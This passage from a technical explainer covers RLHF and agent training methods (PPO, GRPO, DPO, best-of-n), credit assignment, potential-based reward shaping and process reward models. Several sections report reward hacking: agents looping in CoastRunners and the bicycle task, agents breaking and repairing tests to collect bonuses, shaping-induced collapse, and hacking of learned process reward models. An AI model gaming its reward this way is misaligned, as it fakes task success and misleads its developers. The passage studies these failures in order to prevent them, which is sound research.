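where $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change in parameters that most quickly makes the output more likely. A better-than-expected output becomes more likely and a worse-than-expected one less likely.

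PPO refines this method. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished reply.
2. The software charges the KL penalty token by token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference policy gives it 0.1, then at β = 0.1 that token costs 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 points.
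3. A second network, the value model, forecasts the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in the forecast. If adding the renewal date raises the forecast from 1.0 to 1.4, the date earns an advantage of about 0.4, minus any KL charge.
4. The software updates the policy several times on the same replies, limiting each token's change, and then collects new replies.

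For the limit in the last step, PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the reply. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two, the policy maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip restricts the ratio to the given range and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. Take a token with an old probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective improves until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stops improving. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from going below 0.08. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become 1.5 times as likely, the objective counts the full −1.5 instead of the clipped −1.2, so training still has a reason to reverse the change.

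Schulman and colleagues scored each method on seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy set at 0 and the best result at 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with no limit averaged −0.39, largely because of one task. Clipping restricts how far the policy moves from the previous policy, but many small clipped steps could still take it far from the reference policy. The KL penalty in RLHF restricts that distance.

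PPO's main drawback is its memory use, because it needs the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model that is usually about as large as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's value model as a copy of the reward model. They kept both networks small, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The value model is also hard to train, since it must forecast the reward at every token from a score that arrives only at the end. Errors in these forecasts make the advantages wrong too. Even when training works, PPO only approximates the ideal solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this approximation requires a sufficiently flexible policy and training that has nearly converged.

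### GRPO: comparing attempts at the same task

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value model. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward serves as the forecast. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

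Suppose the coding agent tries to fix the renewal bug four times and only the first attempt passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. All tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so GRPO gives useful and wasted steps within it the same credit. The rest of the method resembles PPO, except that GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the training objective instead of in the reward.

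*DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and β = 0.04. It updated the policy only once per batch, so the ratio $\rho$ was 1 at that update and clipping had no effect. Accuracy on MATH, the harder of its two main benchmarks, rose from 46.8% before reinforcement learning to 51.7% after.

If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. The policy also learns nothing from tasks that the agent always solves.

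Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects too. A lone success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of 7.9, so training strongly reinforces whatever the agent did that time, including any lucky or irrelevant steps. Three closing messages with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The division makes the weak signal usable when a reward model's scores barely differ, but it magnifies errors in those scores just as much. It also rescales the reward relative to the KL penalty by a different amount for each prompt, so GRPO's target is not exactly the ideal solution for a single β.

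The original formula also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a 1,000-token attempt gets a tenth of the weight of one in a 100-token attempt. Lambert warns that such length effects can make a model reason for too long or avoid strategies that need more tokens, depending on the direction of the bias. The DAPO variant uses separate upper and lower clipping limits, among other changes. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), DAPO addresses vanishing training signals and entropy collapse, in which a policy's outputs lose their variety.

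### DPO: fitting the comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the policy into the reward model's loss gives

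$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy has made an output. In the example at β = 1, the terse, partial and full messages have implicit rewards of −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by 0.77.

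Training starts with both implicit rewards at 0, which corresponds to predicting that people choose each output half the time. Each update makes the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, and the size of the update depends on how wrong the current prediction is. The policy has to change more when β is small. To predict that people choose one output 73% of the time, the policy must multiply the odds of that output over the other by 2.7 at β = 1, but by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

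In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it at summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Its weakness is that the comparisons stay fixed while the policy changes. The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall even if the policy makes both less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. The lost probability then goes to outputs that were not in the comparisons. If the data always favours one output over another, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the KL penalty implied by β may not keep the policy close to the reference model.

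In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, using DPO and two similar methods. With a weak KL constraint, quality often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. The probability of preferred answers fell during both the early improvement and the later decline, so the fall was not a problem in itself.

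Training a model on its own correct answers can work better when the answers come from the current policy rather than the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two methods and found similar results early on, when the policy had changed little, but clearly better results from the current policy's answers by the end.

### Best-of-n: choosing without training

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's parameters. It shows the user only the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. With the three closing messages and $n = 4$, the user sees the terse message only if all four samples are terse, which has a probability of $0.6^4 = 0.13$. The user sees the full message if it appears at least once, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$. The partial message has the remaining probability of 0.53. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.21, close to the 1.26 that the ideal solution achieves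 at the same KL divergence.

Researchers often calculate that divergence as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 3.17 for $n = 64$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not an equality. In the example, the true value is 0.52. The formula is accurate when each possible output is so rare that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. With only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected output beats a fresh sample from the reference policy, as judged by the reward model, at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 80% for $n = 4$.

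Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the KL-regularised solution also depends on their size. This helps explain why reward models' benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results. It also means that an absurdly high score has no more effect than one that is barely the highest. But each use takes $n$ times as much computation, and a 50% chance of finding a one-in-a-million output would require about 700,000 samples. An agent would also need $n$ separate copies of its environment, because it cannot take back an email or a payment from a rejected attempt. Developers can avoid repeating the extra computation at every use by training the policy to imitate its own selected outputs, a method called rejection sampling.

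| Method | Learns from | Models it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Scores for new outputs | Policy, reference, value model and grader | Poor forecasts give wrong advantages |
| GRPO | Scores for several attempts at each task | Policy and grader, plus a reference if β > 0 | Groups in which all attempts score the same |
| DPO | A fixed set of comparisons | Policy and reference | Policy drifts away from the outputs that people compared |
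| Best-of-n | Nothing; it selects at the time of use | Policy and grader | Rare outputs, and cost that grows with n |

### What developers use for chat models and agents

Published recipes for chat models combine several methods. Lambert writes in a textbook last updated in November 2026 that developers always start by training the model to imitate good examples, then use some mixture of reinforcement learning, rejection sampling and direct methods such as DPO. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for imitation and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 began with a small set of reasoning examples and large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Its developers then used rejection sampling to build a training set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with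 reinforcement learning that combined verifiable rewards and preference reward models.

DPO is much simpler to run, but Lambert reports that reinforcement learning still gives better results. One reason he gives is that it can improve one skill without damaging others. The last stage of Tülu 3's training used only mathematics, for instance, and the model kept its other abilities. He admits that the overall benefit is hard to quantify, so his claim rests more on a practitioner's judgement than on a controlled comparison.

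GRPO and its variants are replacing PPO for training agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard, with each attempt in a group being a whole trajectory. Projects differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *DeepDiver* (2025), which trained a web-search agent, kept it, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trained a model to use tools for mathematics, left it out. Leaving it out sets β = 0, which in the ideal solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs. That is easier to justify when a program checks the answer, as in the mathematics project, than when a learned reward model estimates its quality.

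Long trajectories also complicate the updates. Some attempts take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves hardware idle. Developers therefore keep updating the policy while other attempts are still running, so some trajectories come from an older version of it. Even when the parameters are identical, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and these differences add up over thousands of tokens. A common correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. The open-source framework Open Instruct sets the cap at 2.

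For several 2026 models, developers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a model as specialists in different domains, then merged their skills into one model through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own outputs and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists would have given each token. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten each. GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning before its distillation.

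## Why is one reward at the end hard to learn from, and when is it safe to add more?

A single reward at the end of an attempt shows whether the agent succeeded, but not which of its actions caused the result. Working that out is called the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose the subscription program also contains an old copy of the renewal function that no other code uses. At turn 3, the coding agent opens this copy by mistake. It then does 40 turns of good work on the copy, reproducing the crash, handling 29 February correctly, writing tests and updating the documentation. The hidden tests run the live function, which still crashes, so the reward is 0. If exactly one of three other attempts succeeded, GRPO gives every token in this attempt the same advantage, −0.58. The update discourages the good work in turns 4 to 43 as strongly as the mistake in turn 3.

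Over many attempts, these errors tend to cancel out. Writing tests also occurs in successful attempts, where training reinforces it, while opening the wrong file mostly leads to failure. But this can take thousands of attempts when an action has only a small effect. If an action raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 46 attempts with the action and 46 without it. If the action raises the chance only to 32%, that takes about 4,300 attempts of each kind.

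Longer trajectories make the problem worse. In Zhang's survey, a reply to an easy mathematics problem has about 500 tokens, while the software-engineering agents mentioned earlier averaged about 131,000 per attempt, and all of those tokens share one reward. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than with a single turn. This is a rough calculation based on how the variance of the update grows, not a measurement.

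### Tokens, turns and hidden state

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards, where a state contains everything that affects what can happen next. For a language model, researchers can define these per token or per turn.

In the token-level view, each token is an action, and the state is the request plus the text so far. Each action adds one token to that text to give the next state. To estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed, researchers can feed its text back to the model, let it continue several times and count the successes.

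In the turn-level view, the agent's whole output in a turn is one action, and the environment then responds. The same command can give different results depending on files, servers and web pages that the agent only partly sees. Credit assignment in this view means working out which turn mattered and which tokens within it did. In the example, the mistake is in the few tokens of turn 3 that name the wrong file.

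Hidden state can make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example that also works for the coding agent. Suppose half of all attempts start with an outdated cache of compiled code. A warning appears on the agent's screen in those attempts, and the agent clears the cache only when it sees the warning. The training log leaves out the warning, so the recorded history is the same in every attempt. Every attempt succeeds. Two opposite explanations fit this log:

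| Explanation | Outdated cache, if the agent had not cleared it | Fresh cache, if the agent had cleared it | Average effect of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing is useful | Failure | Success | +0.5 |
| Clearing is harmful | Success | Failure | −0.5 |

More attempts of the same kind would not answer the question, because the log has no record of what would have happened after the other choice. Researchers can answer it by restoring the environment to the same state, trying both actions, and letting the same policy continue from each. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under that policy. Feeding the transcript back to the model is not enough, because that does not restore the cache. Restoring the full state may be practical for a coding agent that works in a disposable copy of a computer but is much harder for one that uses live websites.

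### How extra rewards go wrong

One response is to reward progress along the way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

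Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a short path on which the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1 point. With no time limit, the agent can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

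OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a similar failure in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

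Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from earning more by looping, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still change which trajectories earn the most. For example, if the agent has few turns, reproducing the crash before editing, which earns the earlier bonus of 0.1, might lower its chance of passing the hidden tests from 60% to 55%. It would then earn 0.65 on average, compared with 0.60 for going straight to the fix, so training would favour the less successful behaviour. A bonus for every valid tool call is riskier still, because the agent can earn more by delaying the end of the task.

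### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that avoids these problems. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is meant to indicate how promising the state is. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

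The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards, so a reward $t$ steps later counts $\gamma^t$ times as much. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent gains reward equal to the rise in potential when it makes progress and loses the same amount when it undoes that progress.

Suppose the coding agent can see five tests, four of which pass at the start. One designer gives a reward of 0.2 whenever a failing test passes. Another uses the share of passing tests as the potential, with $\gamma = 1$, and sets the potential to 0 when the attempt ends. The agent fixes the bug, deliberately breaks the code and repairs it again.

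| Step | Tests passing afterwards | Bonus of 0.2 per repair | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 5 of 5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Break the code | 4 of 5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Repair it | 5 of 5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| End the attempt | Potential set to 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Under the simple bonus, each round of breaking and repairing earns another 0.2, so ten rounds earn twice as much as passing the hidden tests. Under the potential, each round earns nothing. The extra rewards also total −0.8 whether the agent fixes the bug and stops or gives up immediately. They therefore cannot make one attempt worth more than another, and the outcome reward determines which is best.

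The same is true of any potential. Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two terms cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so the average total reward $J$ of every policy changes by the same amount:

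$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

All policies therefore keep their order, so the best one stays the best. Subtracting a KL penalty from both sides does not change this order, so the result also covers the RLHF objective. In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0 if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The cancellation works only if $F$ uses the same discount factor as the training algorithm. If training uses $\gamma = 0.99$ but the designer leaves it out of $F$, the agent earns 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.002 each time it repairs and then breaks a test.

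Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make an inferior policy the best one in some task. A step reward that does not come from a potential adds up to different totals along different routes between the same states. One can then construct a task where the worse route's original reward is lower by less than this difference, so the extra reward makes its total higher. Such a step reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing this requires knowing that task's rewards and what each action leads to.

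The theorem also applies when the original reward is faulty. If the hidden tests miss a bug, a policy that exploits the bug keeps its advantage under potential-based shaping.

### The end of an attempt

Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The final potential has to be 0 because no later step subtracts it. Otherwise the agent keeps a bonus that depends on where it finished.

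Suppose a careful patch passes the hidden tests 60% of the time but fails one of the five visible tests because that test is out of date. A quick patch passes all the visible tests but passes the hidden ones only 50% of the time. If the designer leaves the final potential at the share of visible tests that pass, the worse patch earns more on average. The quick patch earns 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 and the careful one earns 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, before subtracting the same starting potential from both.

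This matters for LLM agents because they often run out of turns, tokens or time. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that a cut-off attempt can stop in a state with any potential, which can change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restores the guarantee that the best policy stays the same by setting the potential to 0 whenever an attempt ends, even when attempts vary in length. An agent that raises the number of passing tests from two to four before time runs out then gains 0.4 along the way, loses 0.8 at the end and finishes with −0.4, the same total as if it had done nothing. Designers who want to reward partial success must give up the guarantee, and the 2023 paper keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning.

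*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that the guarantee holds when a controller manages the software around a frozen language model and each attempt has a limited length. But its experiments set every potential to 0, so they do not test whether shaping helps.

### Potential-based rewards under GRPO

If all attempts in a group start from the same state, potential-based rewards add the same number to each attempt's total. In a version of GRPO that uses only these totals, subtracting the group average removes that number, so the shaping has no effect. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the final potential is not 0, the step rewards reduce to a single bonus for the finished response. That bonus depends on what the model wrote, so the telescoping sum alone does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

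An algorithm benefits from step rewards only if it gives different steps or tokens different advantages. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this with token rewards that sum to 0 within each turn. They leave the attempt's total reward unchanged and adjust the tokens' advantages separately. But a zero sum does not make a reward safe. They note that policy invariance, which means the added reward doesn't change which policy is best, would require a fixed potential that depends only on the state.

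GRPO's division by the standard deviation creates a more serious danger. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail, but one earns an extra 0.01 from shaping. That attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a real success among three failures. Making the bonus smaller does not help. If $s_i$ is attempt $i$'s shaping score and λ is the weight on it, then in a group of failures

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(s)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)},$$

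and λ cancels out.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on agents with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. A completed task was worth 10 points, while the prediction rewards could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. Even so, all eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the division by the standard deviation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks.

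The 4-billion-parameter agent's final success rates show which part of the set-up was responsible:

| Prediction reward | Treatment of the group's rewards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Standard GRPO | 49.5% |
| Yes | Standard GRPO | 1.0% |
| Yes | No division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| Yes | Standard GRPO, skipping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| No | No division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

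Reducing the weight tenfold did not prevent the collapse. Most of these figures come from single runs with a standard error of about 3 points, so the differences between roughly 50% and 53% mean little. The fall to 1% is far too large to be noise. Removing the division made the prediction reward safe, but the agent did just as well with no prediction reward at all.

Wang's prediction score is not a true potential, because it rates the agent's prediction rather than the state of the environment. But a true potential could have the same problem, because the training software normalised the rewards of individual steps, pooled across the group, and these vary even when every attempt has the same total.

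Ordinary bonuses and penalties can cause the same kind of collapse. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) added a length penalty to GRPO training on school mathematics, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest got the highest reward. Over four runs, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from about 72% to an average of 8%. When training skipped groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, accuracy was 75%. Skipping groups with identical total rewards did not help, because the length penalty gave wrong answers different rewards. In a single run without division by the standard deviation, accuracy held at 72%.

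A 7-billion-parameter model that already solved 91% of the problems produced almost no groups in which every attempt failed. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that are hard for the model, which are also where designers most want to add rewards. Bonuses that favoured longer or better-formatted wrong answers did not cause a collapse, but Yu tested each in a single run of 40 updates.

### Partial information and changing scores

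An agent rarely sees the full state of its environment, but a potential can depend on the history instead. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials based on all the states visited so far. For the coding agent, the potential could rise by 0.1 once the transcript shows that the agent has reproduced the crash. Unlike the one-off bonus described above, this 0.1 is subtracted when the attempt ends, so it cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

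Designers can also have a language model rate the agent's progress. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends using these ratings as potentials. The theorem does not cover systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes a general reward function, so a badly written function can change the best policy. Ratings used as potentials still need monitoring because, according to the paper, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the ratings are malformed or out of range.

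Ratings may also change during training, for instance because developers retrain the model that produces them. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each step uses the potentials that applied when the agent reached the two states:

$$F(s,t,s',t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t),$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the two arrival times. Suppose that $\Phi$ is 0.6 when the agent reaches a state. The next step must subtract 0.6, even if a new version of the rating model would now give the state 0.5. If the software subtracts 0.5 instead, the agent keeps 0.1 that it should have paid back. The potentials never have to settle down, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated their result with random ones that kept changing.

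Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this mistake can arise when developers train on stored attempts and recompute only some of the potentials. He also argues that when a potential depends on the learner's own parameters, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner, not automatically to the original task. In GRPO, if two attempts in a group start under different versions of the rating model, their starting potentials differ, and subtracting the group average no longer removes them. Scoring the whole group with one version avoids this.

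### Preserving the best policy or learning it faster

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. A potential of 0 everywhere satisfies every condition but has no effect, and a bad potential can slow learning down. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table estimating the future reward from each action in each state. It proves that shaping with a fixed potential leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the table before training starts. A potential therefore works like an initial guess about how good each state is. If the initial values are too low, the time needed to reach a goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

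LLM agents do not learn from such a table, so the equivalence does not carry over exactly, but they also need a potential that gives useful information about the current state. Klassen explains that in Ng and colleagues' theory, the ideal potential of a state is the most reward any policy could still earn from it. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent had to cross a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They approximated the ideal potential as the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

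For assigning credit, a more useful potential is the current policy's chance of success from each state. Suppose that chance is 50% until turn 3, when the coding agent opens the wrong copy of the renewal function and the chance falls to 10%. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent immediately loses 0.4 points for that mistake. The next 40 turns of good work in the wrong file leave the chance near 10%, so the potential adds almost no reward or penalty for them. But someone has to estimate the chance of success after every turn, and it changes as the policy learns. The share of passing tests is much easier to compute and also satisfies the theorem, but opening the wrong file does not change it, so it would not reveal the mistake at turn 3.

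## Which methods reward an agent's intermediate steps, and do they help?

Penalising the coding agent for opening the wrong file at turn 3 requires an estimate of how each step changed the chance of success. Researchers first produced such estimates for mathematics, where a person can check a written solution one step at a time.

### From human labels to progress rewards

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on final answers alone produced about as many wrong answers as training on steps, with much less labelling. Reducing faulty reasoning behind correct answers required either step labels or a reward model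 whose scores resembled them. The best results lowered the rate of wrong final answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct-answer solutions with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) studied harder competition problems. Labelers marked the steps of 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and produced 800,000 labels. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score a solution. Given 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but smaller controlled experiments also favoured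 step labels. These results are for best-of-n selection, and the team did not use the scores to train a policy.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels solution steps automatically instead of relying on human labelers. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the answers. A hard label marks the step as correct if at least one completion succeeds, while a soft label records the share that succeed. Reinforcement learning with these step rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%, so rewarding the steps accounted for only about 2 points of each gain.

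A state's chance of success differs from the value of the step that led to it. Suppose the coding agent starts with a 0.3 chance of fixing the renewal bug. It finds the right code, reproduces the crash and then edits the unused copy of the function. The table assumes eight completions from each step.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Probability of a "correct" hard label | Change in the chance of success |
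|---|---|---|---|
| Find the renewal code | 0.4 | 98% | +0.1 |
| Reproduce the crash | 0.7 | over 99% | +0.3 |
| Edit the unused copy | 0.2 | 83% | −0.5 |

The hard label would usually mark the mistaken third step as correct. If the soft label were the reward, that step would still get about 0.2, and a pointless extra step taken when the chance was 0.7 would get another 0.7. Rewarding the change in that chance gives the mistake −0.5 and the pointless step 0.

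Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of progress reward in *Rewarding Progress*, measuring the change with a separate policy called the prover. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because a prover that always succeeds or always fails shows no difference between steps. Reinforcement learning with their progress rewards reached over 6% higher accuracy than with an outcome reward model, using a fifth to a sixth of the samples.

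Measuring small changes takes many completions, however. With eight completions before a step and eight after, the estimated change has a standard error of about 0.24, too large to detect the 0.1 gain in the first row. It would take about 180 completions on each side for that gain to reach two standard errors. For an agent, every completion also means restoring the environment and running its tools again. Zhang notes in the survey of credit assignment that a single reset can take seconds to minutes. AgentPRM, one of the methods in that survey, avoids the reruns by training a network to forecast success, adjusting each forecast using the one from the next turn. The AgentPRM paper reports eight times better sample efficiency than with repeated completions.

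### Why DeepSeek-R1 left process rewards out

DeepSeek-AI's report on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, it is unclear what counts as a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that these models rank finished answers well, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computing.

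The first objection is weaker for agents, because every tool call marks a natural boundary between steps. The second is stronger, because whether a search query was a good idea may depend on what it returns, whereas a person can check a line of algebra as written.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) respond to the third objection. They attribute much of the hacking to the usual practice of adding up step scores, which lets high scores hide a bad step. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 totals 1.9, while a sound one-step solution totals 0.8. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score instead, so the first solution gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.8. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the data reduced hacking further, so PURE does not make a learned grader safe on its own.

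Precise credit assignment takes more computation, so with a fixed computing budget, a developer can collect either more attempts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. It is still unclear which works better, and Zhang found no paper that compares them systematically. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes worth the extra computation as trajectories get longer.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

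Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO), introduced by Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), gets step-level credit from attempts that GRPO collects anyway. It first computes each attempt's usual GRPO advantage. It then searches the whole group for moments when the environment was in the same state, and compares the actions that the agent took there. Each action's return is the reward that eventually followed, discounted for every step in between. The action's step advantage is its return minus the average return from that state, which some versions also divide by the standard deviation. The final advantage adds the two levels:

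$$A = A_{\text{attempt}} + \omega A_{\text{step}},$$

where $\omega$ is the weight on the step level.

Suppose a shopping agent makes three attempts to buy a particular mug, and all three reach the same page of search results. The second attempt visits that page twice. With a discount factor of 0.95, the comparison looks like this:

| Action on the results page | What follows | Return | Step advantage |
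|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 opens the right mug | Success 3 steps later | 0.86 | +0.24 |
| Attempt 2 goes to the next page | Returns, then success 5 steps later | 0.77 | +0.15 |
| Attempt 2 opens the right mug | Success 3 steps later | 0.86 | +0.24 |
| Attempt 3 opens the wrong mug | Failure | 0 | −0.62 |

GRPO would give both of the second attempt's actions the same advantage. GiGPO gives the detour less credit than opening the right mug.

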